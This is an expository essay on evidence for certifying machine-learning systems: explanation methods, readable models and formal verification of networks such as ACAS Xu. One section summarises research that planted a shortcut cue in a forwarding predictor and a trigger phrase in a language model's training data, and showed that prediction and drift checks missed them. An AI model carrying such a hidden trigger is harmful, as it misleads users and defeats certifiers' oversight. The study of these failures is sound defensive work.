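The third method, DiCE, looks for changes to a patient's record that would reverse the advice. For one patient, the network put the probability that ventilation should continue at 0.93. DiCE found three altered records that lowered it to 0.44, 0.36 and 0.17. Each changed at least five features, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness for that patient, though they add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust. Even for this patient, a smaller change could still reverse the advice, because DiCE searches for examples without proving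 that it has found the smallest change.

All three altered records include a different ventilator mode and a successful breathing trial, in which the patient breathes without the machine's full support. A successful trial is good medical evidence that the patient is ready, but staff arrange the trial and change the mode, often because they already expect to remove the tube. The network may be detecting that staff have begun the process, as the braking network detected that the driver had pressed the pedal. If so, it would score well on old records but give little help to a doctor waiting for its advice before starting. Clinicians would probably find the ranking reasonable either way, so a better check would be to measure the network's performance on records from before staff had taken any of these steps.

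#### Where the results enter the argument

The argument covers each phase of development in turn.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the six models | The network was a justified choice | Assurance that the readable models had a fair trial |
| Influential training records | Training took account of the safety requirement | More test patients, and reasons for the other training choices |
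| Ranking of features | The predictions rest on valid clinical factors | A test that the ranking is faithful |
| Altered patient records | The network is robust | Results for more patients |

Jia and colleagues mark the claims about training and robustness as incomplete and leave the branches on data quality and technical validation empty. They consider the explanations a valuable part of the safety case but say the evidence does not justify using the network on patients, which would often require a clinical trial.

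Jia and colleagues also give reasons why better explanations would not be enough. Evaluations of explanation methods can conflict, and two that they cite reached different conclusions about plain gradients. They repeat computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one could replace the model. Finally, an explanation describes what a model does without establishing that the model should do it, and in this case clinicians have to make that judgement. Jia and colleagues would add methods such as automated checks of the program code and formal verification.

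### When a ranking is the wrong kind of evidence

A faithful explanation can still be the wrong kind of evidence for a claim. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) starts from how ISO/PAS 8800 describes the origin of an AI error. A triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which causes an error that can spread through the system. Applying SHAP to a driving model produces a list of features ranked by importance. The list does not show how one event causes another, so making it more accurate cannot turn it into the causal chain that the standard describes.

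Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA turned this observation into a scoring scheme. They took 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning, and divided them among seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification require a directed chain of cause and effect, a measured size for each effect, control for confounders, and a list of triggering conditions.

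They then judged whether each of six classes of method could meet each criterion in principle, however well or badly someone applied it.

| Method | Type | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Causal | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Causal | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Example-based | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Correlational | 4 | 6 | 9 |
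| Written reasoning from the driving model | Language-based | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Correlational | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a rule for calculating each effect from its causes. A method earns 2 points for satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing. For each stage, the scheme compares the best causal method with the best of the others:

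gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

In hazard identification, the structural causal model scores all 8 points and the next best method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. SHAP, for example, is admissible evidence when engineers define safety requirements or verify the model.

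The point about the ranked list is sound, and a certifier can apply it without the scores. The percentages depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. Where a standard requires causes, they take it to mean causes in Pearl's sense, established by intervention. They acknowledge that engineers may mean only a well-reasoned account, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their three verdicts stay the same if any single score is lowered by one step, but a different reading of "cause" would change several scores at once. They also did all the scoring themselves, and propose that outside raters repeat it.

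#### The test on driving clips

A causal graph gets full marks for having arrows, even if the arrows are wrong. To see what the methods produce in practice, Priyadershi and colleagues ran three of the six on one of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models, using 1,996 clips of real driving. They degraded the images in seven ways at several strengths, which gave 40 versions of each clip including the original, and recorded how far the planned path moved.

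The causal model recovered only three of the seven kinds of damage: brightening, darkening and random noise. Fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor did not appear in the graph. A simple comparison of the path before and after the damage found an effect for all seven.

The fitting method probably caused these omissions. It keeps an arrow only if a statistical test finds strong enough evidence of a link, and the missing kinds of damage had smaller effects and fewer rows of data. When Priyadershi and colleagues relaxed the test's threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, fog appeared in the graph, but the other three, including rain, were still missing at 0.10. An engineer who used the original graph as a list of hazards would have overlooked all four.

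When the researchers brightened the image in one clip of a car slowly approaching a stop signal, the car's planned path moved by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, the causal model identified a downstream symptom instead, and the driving model's written reasoning did not change. The clip is an illustration, not a fair comparison, because Priyadershi and colleagues chose it from cases in which the reasoning stayed the same. SHAP was also explaining a separate model, which predicted how far the path would move and accounted for only about 12% of the variation in that distance.

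Accident investigators would have to work backwards from the car's behaviour to the cause. In one attempt to do this from the recorded signals, the kind of damage was identified correctly 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% that would have come from always guessing the most common kind.

The before-and-after comparison is an intervention that measures a causal effect, because Priyadershi and colleagues damaged the images themselves and left everything else in each clip unchanged. They undersell it by describing it as correlational evidence that can serve for screening. The comparison does not show the steps between the rain and the planned path, but this plain experiment still produced the most complete causal evidence in the study, and the fitted explanation lost more than half of it.

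### Evidence that nobody checks

The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether explanations belong in certification. Some expected them to matter little, because regulators can set performance thresholds or because no explanation method will be robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations to find faults, wanted to include them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure how explainable a system is, at least without studying its users.

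The experts had found explanations useful for catching errors but saw little potential in them for assuring safety. Some methods had given different results when repeated, and in some projects the domain experts had no time to study the explanations.

Certification has no procedure for catching a false explanation, and Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for checking. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that an explanation is correct with today's methods. If certifiers do the checking, they will need specialist knowledge to examine how the applicant produced the explanation. They cannot simply repeat the analysis as they would a crash test, because a stable attribution method produces the same map each time, whether or not the map is faithful.

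The 15 experts lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and Fresz and colleagues found them through their own contacts. The researchers think further interviews would have added little, since the main opinions converged. But people from overlapping professional circles may agree more than the field as a whole does, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common each view is.

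The European research project SAFEXPLAIN tried to supply some of the missing procedures for cars, trains and spacecraft. According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects, it began from the view that safety requirements make explainable and traceable deep learning a necessity. A progress report to March 2024, CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, describes a development process and system designs for networks with different degrees of responsibility for safety. It also describes checks for three situations in which nobody should trust a prediction:

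- The input is unlike the training data, for example because a dog appears before a network trained only on people.
- The input is familiar, but the model is unreliable on it.
- The input contains too little information, for example because objects overlap.

An operator can use these checks to decide when to distrust a network, but they don't explain why it gave its answer. The progress report adds that relevant organisations had assessed the development process favourably. This is an encouraging sign about how such systems are built, but it does not show that any explanation of a network is faithful.

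The project later made more of its work public. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reported a demonstration of its software platform in July 2025. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) came out in September, as the project ended. Such a catalogue could help an assessor choose the conditions for testing an explanation.

### Same predictions, different reasons

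If explanations are such doubtful evidence, a certifier might prefer to rely on predictions alone. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint from August 2026, offer a proof that this cannot be enough. They take two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input, v, which is zero in all the data used for certification:

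reliable model: score = s(x)
compromised model: score = s(x) + 8v

Both models give the same output for every example in those data, so they have the same accuracy, confidence and value of any other measure based on examples, labels and outputs. Once v becomes 1 in service, the compromised model starts to fail. In a small simulation, its accuracy in service was 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the reliable model. The gradient of the score with respect to v is 0 for one model and 8 for the other, so someone who reads the gradients can tell the models apart.

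The proof is correct, and it formalizes the example of the two landing networks with identical records. Its conclusion that detection requires access to the model's structure holds only if the certifier is limited to data in which v is zero. A certifier who is allowed to choose the inputs can set v to 1 and watch the score change without seeing any weights. This takes a dozen trials for a dozen inputs, but nobody can try every pattern in a camera picture, so inspecting the network could be an advantage there.

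But inspection can fail in the same way as testing. Suppose the compromised model adds max(0, 8v − 4) instead of 8v. On ordinary data, where v is 0, this term and its gradient are both zero, so a certifier who reads the gradients sees nothing wrong. When v is 1, the term adds 4 to the score.

Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. They added a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded messages in the training data, then put the cue into other messages. The share of these that the model wrongly expected to spread rose from 28% to 88%, while its accuracy on validation data prepared in the same way rose from 0.73 to 0.89. To monitor its reasons, they compared the list of feature scores φ with a reference list φ₀ from an earlier period:

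drift = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

Drift is 0 when the two lists are proportional, and it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger. The certificate would not have detected the attack, because drift stayed below the preprint's limit of 0.20. A person reading the list might well have noticed it, because half of the 20 features whose scores rose most were parts of the planted cue.

Low drift also does not mean that an explanation is faithful. The preprint calls 1 − drift "fidelity", but this measures only whether the model's feature scores have stayed the same. For example, a landing aid that had always relied on the windsock would match its own reference perfectly.

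Explanations did worse in the test on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class of training examples, the phrase produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Measures of prediction on clean text hardly changed, and neither did the feature scores, because the phrase never appeared in the texts used for the check. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that they ran the attack only once at each strength. In a separate test with different amounts of training data, drift stayed at or above 0.20. The drift limit could therefore reject sound language models and still fail to expose this kind of trigger.

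### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can put these questions to any explanation in a safety case:

1. Which claim does it support, and how does that claim bear on a hazard? "The network is explainable" is too vague to assess. "The network finds the pad when the windsock is out of view" is specific enough to test.
2. Is it the right kind of evidence for the claim? A ranking cannot establish a causal chain, and an account of one decision cannot establish what the system will do in others.
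3. Does it describe the version that will go into service? Jia and colleagues advise developers to produce new explanations whenever they update a model. Converting a network to run on aircraft hardware should count as an update.
4. Which inputs does it cover, and who chose them? Results for one patient, or for texts without the trigger phrase, leave most of the question open.
5. What experiment could have shown it to be false? The applicant should have written down the expected result first, then changed the supposed cause and recorded what the system did.
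6. Do other methods, settings and random starting values lead to the same conclusion? The applicant should report every analysis, including those that disagreed.
7. What does it leave unexplained, and what limits the harm that the unexplained part could do?
8. How often does the method miss faults that an independent team has planted, including faults that ordinary inputs never trigger?
9. Who vouches that it is correct? That person needs access to the model, enough expertise to challenge the method, and no stake in the certificate.
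10. If it turned out to be false, what would still keep the system safe? If the answer is a long test record and a backup system, the certifier can tolerate some doubt about the explanation. If the answer is nothing, even a 1% chance of error may be far too high.

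## Models built to be readable

If nobody can vouch for an explanation of an opaque network, a certifier might ask why the applicant used an opaque network at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for such decisions people should use models they can read directly. Her argument has four main premises:

1. An explanation from a separate method cannot match an opaque model everywhere, so it will sometimes be wrong.
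2. A readable model needs no separate explanation, because what people read is what the model computes.
3. For most high-stakes problems, a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Finding that model takes more computing and expert time, but this costs less than a flawed decision.

Premise 1 is a strong objection to attribution scores and similar approximations. It seems weaker against a short summary that holds for every input, such as "It brakes only when the dashboard light is on". In that case, though, a wire from the light to the brakes could replace the network.

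Premise 3 is the main point of dispute. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but she is mostly talking about tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, correcting the data and retraining.

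Rudin's best-known example is less convincing. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says people could probably read it if its owner published it. The example is good evidence against secrecy, but we can learn little from it about neural networks.

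She also expects readable models to exist because a finite dataset usually allows many models of similar accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. This is plausible, but it complicates certification, because models that agree on the data can disagree on other inputs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that even readable models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. A readable model may therefore be the wrong one, though an expert can at least inspect its patterns and reject those that make no sense.

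### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

The rule was true of the data because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, the networks might have learned a similar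 pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved a model's score.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model. For a patient with features x₁ to xₙ and a probability of death p, the model is:

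ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve, learned from the data, that turns the value of one feature into a risk score. An extended version, GA²M, adds terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for selected pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 46 features and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, so if all other terms are zero, the total is −1.85 and the risk is 13.6%. If the asthma term subtracts 0.5, the total becomes −2.35 and the risk falls to 8.7%. A doctor can see this drop on the asthma graph without running any patients through the model. An expert can then set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves.

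The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently considered those rates normal, and the dataset listed them as 0.

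Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. They repeated the comparison on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
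| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models did as well as the opaque ones here, but the comparison did not include the neural networks from the 1990s. According to Caruana and colleagues, those networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

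The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the few that matter most for one patient, but a certifier who needs a global explanation would have to check them all. Premise 2 is therefore only partly true of a model this large. The curves also describe correlations, so a reader needs medical knowledge to see that the asthma curve reflects treatment and not biology. Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that excellent test accuracy does not make a medical model safe to use, and that an expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

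### How large the gap is on tables

Older comparisons favour Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. For a safety function, though, the remaining 10% could include most of the dangerous cases.

Recent results depend heavily on which readable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Short mathematical formulas and additive models built from boosted trees usually performed best at predicting a number, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two groups. The paper included no opaque models, but it cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues,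 2025) as strong evidence that modern additive models need not sacrifice accuracy.

Weaker readable models can perform much worse than less readable ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Boosted trees beat a single decision tree by 0.750 to 0.735 on one dataset and by 0.638 to 0.448 on another. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard of 41 methods on 142 datasets as of October 2026. The leading methods are tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. The top model won 83% of its comparisons with other methods, and the best linear model won 25%. These results refute the claim that linear models are good enough, but not Rudin's broader claim, because the leaderboard has no additive models.

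According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), the results are probably mixed because additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on many features acting together, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

Even among readable models, the more accurate ones can be harder to interpret. Koike (2026) argues that the curves and heat maps of the most accurate additive models are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. *BAM*, Koike's paper, restricts the model to 15 smooth hills or valleys, each covering at most two features. On a bike-rental dataset, this simpler model had a typical error of 66, compared with 49 for the best additive model that included feature pairs and 100 for one that did not. An applicant who claims that a model is readable should therefore also report who was able to read it.

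### Pictures, sound and language

Additive models depend on features that mean something on their own, and a pixel, an instant of sound or a fragment of a word usually doesn't. Suppose there is an edge between two neighbouring pixels when one is bright (1) and the other dark (0). An additive model scores the pair as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), so the two cases with an edge have the same total score as the two without, f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). The model therefore cannot score both edges above both non-edges. A pairwise term solves this for two pixels, but the shape of a windsock depends on hundreds of pixels at once, and the windsock can appear anywhere in the picture.

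Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in vision and proposes making the networks themselves more readable. Her main example is a network that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities. It might call a bird a sparrow because the bird's head and throat look like those of sparrows in the training pictures. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, makes the same claim for a range of designs, even on the hardest image benchmarks.

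A prototype network could expose the landing aid's shortcut if one of its prototypes for "pad" was a windsock. But an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, so only the last step is readable. An engineer can see that a patch of rooftop was matched to a stored circle, but not whether the match was based on its shape, its colour or the shadow across it.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

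A concept bottleneck model splits the decision into two steps. One network scores the picture for concepts that people have chosen, such as "painted circle" or "obstacle". A second, usually simpler model computes the answer from those scores alone. Developers need training pictures labelled with the concepts as well as the answers, but an operator who notices that the network has missed the circle can correct that score and get a new answer.

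The second model can learn to use information in the scores that their names don't describe. Suppose half the training pictures that contain a painted circle show a landing pad with a windsock, and the other half show a playground without one. The first network scores "painted circle" at 0.99 for the pads and 0.91 for the playgrounds, so the second model learns to answer "pad" when the score is above 0.95. The display shows a circle in both cases, but the decision depends on the windsock. A rooftop pad with no windsock in view would score 0.91, and the system would reject it.

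Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c)

Leakage is the information that the exact scores ĉ give about the answer y once the rounded, yes-or-no concepts c are known. In the example, the rounded concept is "yes" for every picture with a circle. Among those pictures, both answers are equally likely given the rounded concept alone, but the exact score determines the answer. The leakage is therefore one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

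Leakage also occurs in experiments. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that told odd handwritten digits from even ones with high accuracy, although its concepts were uninformative for the task. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a kind of shortcut learning and points out that people can then no longer read a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage also makes manual corrections less reliable. Some designs add a path around the concepts to improve accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes this path as a direct route for undeclared information.

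A certifier could require rounded concepts and no bypass. The landing aid would then confuse pads with playgrounds until its developers added another concept, such as the letter H, so they would have to declare what the decision uses. Even a rounded concept may not match its label, so engineers would still have to check that the first network doesn't classify windsocks as circles.

### Opaque perception, readable decisions

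If the concepts are rounded, developers can replace the second model with a decision tree or hand-written rules. A car's network might output "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", and a rule would apply the brakes if the stopping distance is longer than 25 metres. Engineers could trace that rule to a requirement and test each of its conditions, as they do with the aircraft horn.

This design rules out some dangerous shortcuts. The dashboard light cannot trigger the brakes if no rule mentions it and the network passes on only pedestrians and distances. Testers can also check whether the network finds pedestrians without having to judge every driving decision.

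Readable rules do not make the perception network more reliable. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the rules have no other source of information, the car will fail to brake for at least one in 10,000, however good the rules are. The designers must also choose the right concepts for the network to report, because if it reports only people and vehicles, the rules cannot account for a fallen tree.

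### Networks made mostly of zeros

Developers could also try to make the whole network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

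They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only a circuit's parts, the model did much worse on the task.

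Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 words give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 words give only 0.05. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long lists with the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

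Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

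A landing aid needs a much smaller network than a chatbot, so the extra training might be practical for its developer. Running the network on an aircraft's computer with 100 times the usual computation would be harder. These experiments also used language models, so they don't show whether a sparse image network would be equally readable.

### What a certifier could reasonably demand

Readable models are practical when a system works from a modest number of measurements that experts understand. Examples include predicting engine faults from temperatures and pressures, warning that a patient is getting worse, and choosing an action from a list of detected objects. Readable models are not yet practical for finding runways, pedestrians or tumours in raw images, or for understanding speech. In systems that do these tasks, developers can make the decision step readable but not the perception step.

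Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A certifier might turn this into a demand for proof that no readable model would do. Such proofs exist only for narrow classes of model. The three rules for predicting rearrest come from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list of rules that minimises:

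share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list scored better. But the proof covers only lists of rules built from those features and judged on those training cases. It doesn't cover additive models, better features, or methods not yet invented. Nobody can prove that every possible readable model would fail, so a certifier who required such a proof would in effect be banning opaque models.

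Rudin's weaker proposal, that developers of opaque models must report how accurate readable ones are, suits certification better. But the applicant has a strong incentive to let the readable model perform badly. The certifier should therefore choose strong readable models for the comparison in advance, including additive models with pairwise interactions, and have an independent team tune them. The ventilator network described earlier clearly beat logistic regression, but until someone has tried a good additive model on the same records, that result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

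A comparison of readable and opaque models should count dangerous errors as well as overall accuracy, and it shouldn't require the readable model to be equally accurate to be preferred. A fault can raise a model's test score, as it did with asthma, so a certifier could reasonably choose a model that scores slightly lower but that experts have read and corrected. But if the readable model would miss many more dying patients, the opaque one may be safer, provided that other evidence supports it.

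## Assurance without an explanation

A certifier who prefers the opaque model because it misses fewer dying patients still needs evidence that it is safe enough. Premise 4 of the certification argument is that no other evidence would do as well as a faithful explanation. The three main alternatives to such an explanation are a mathematical proof about the network, a monitor that limits the harm the network can do, and statistical tests by people who never look inside it.

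### How a solver checks every input at once

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set. There are too many inputs to try one by one, so most solvers exploit the shape of the ReLU, the common neuron function that replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. Once the side is fixed for every neuron, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values.

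Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The solver can start by bounding each neuron. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose, because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ are never both large.

The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, h₂ is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so the proof is complete.

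A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, and therefore slow to solve in the worst case. In practice, settling one neuron often settles others, as it did in the example. Their solver adjusts values until they fit the network's equations, and splits on a neuron only after several repairs to it have failed. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

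### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs:

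- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's relative heading ψ
- the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int

Each network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Let D be the set of such situations, defined by limits on the five inputs, and let s be the score of each piece of advice. Then:

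for every (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) in D: s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

The solver searches D for a counterexample, a situation in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it exhausts all the cases without finding one, it has proved the property. The table gives this result and some others.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
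|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 4.6 days |
| Similar situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
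| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | None |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 networks that violated the second property turned out to be acceptable. They are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had written a property they did not need. The last row revealed a real fault, a disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

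Earlier certification work had run a system of this kind through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated. A proof can rule it out in those situations too, even when a dormant fault would cause it, because the proof does not depend on knowing what might trigger the fault. Premise 4 is therefore false for properties like the one about an intruder directly ahead. The proof gives a certifier more than a readable account of the network would, and it does not require anyone to explain how the network computes its scores.

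The proof covers only behaviour that somebody thought to write down. It also applies only to the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Their solver rounds numbers as it calculates, and although they added checks to keep the rounding errors small, they acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee a correct result.

### What verifiers can handle now

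Solvers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The best tools calculate bounds on graphics processors and split into cases when the bounds are too loose. Each ACAS Xu property had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas checking some of them originally took days or never finished.

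The smallest networks in the competition had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network came with only 18 problems, some of which involved changing a single pixel. Two transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters because proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Proposers also filtered some sets of problems by difficulty, so 94% is not the success rate to expect on an applicant's network.

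One network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but proofs guaranteed that it would stay correct on only 66.0% if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

Verifiers are programs, and they make mistakes. The winner had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The second-placed tool had none on record, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. A certifier would not want to rely on a tool's record alone. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, so that its errors can be caught before they affect a certificate.

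### Why "there is a pedestrian" is not a property

The ACAS Xu properties can be written because each input has a meaning on its own. For example, "the intruder is near" becomes an upper limit on the distance ρ. The inputs of a camera network are brightness values, and no single value shows whether a person is in view.

To prove that a car's network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a condition on an image's pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write one. Such a condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and could replace the network. A second network could supply the condition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

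Researchers therefore verify a property they can write down, such as that the network's answer for a picture labelled by a person stays the same under small changes. In one set of competition problems, an object detector has to keep finding the same object in a picture of 52 × 52 pixels while the pixels vary within set limits. A proof of this kind does not show that a network will detect the next pedestrian, and the landing aid could pass the check while relying on the windsock.

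Another set of problems restores some of the missing meaning by placing an image generator in front of the network. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close. "A vehicle is 20 metres ahead" is then a condition on one number again. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so if it can't draw a vehicle lying on its side, the proof doesn't cover that case.

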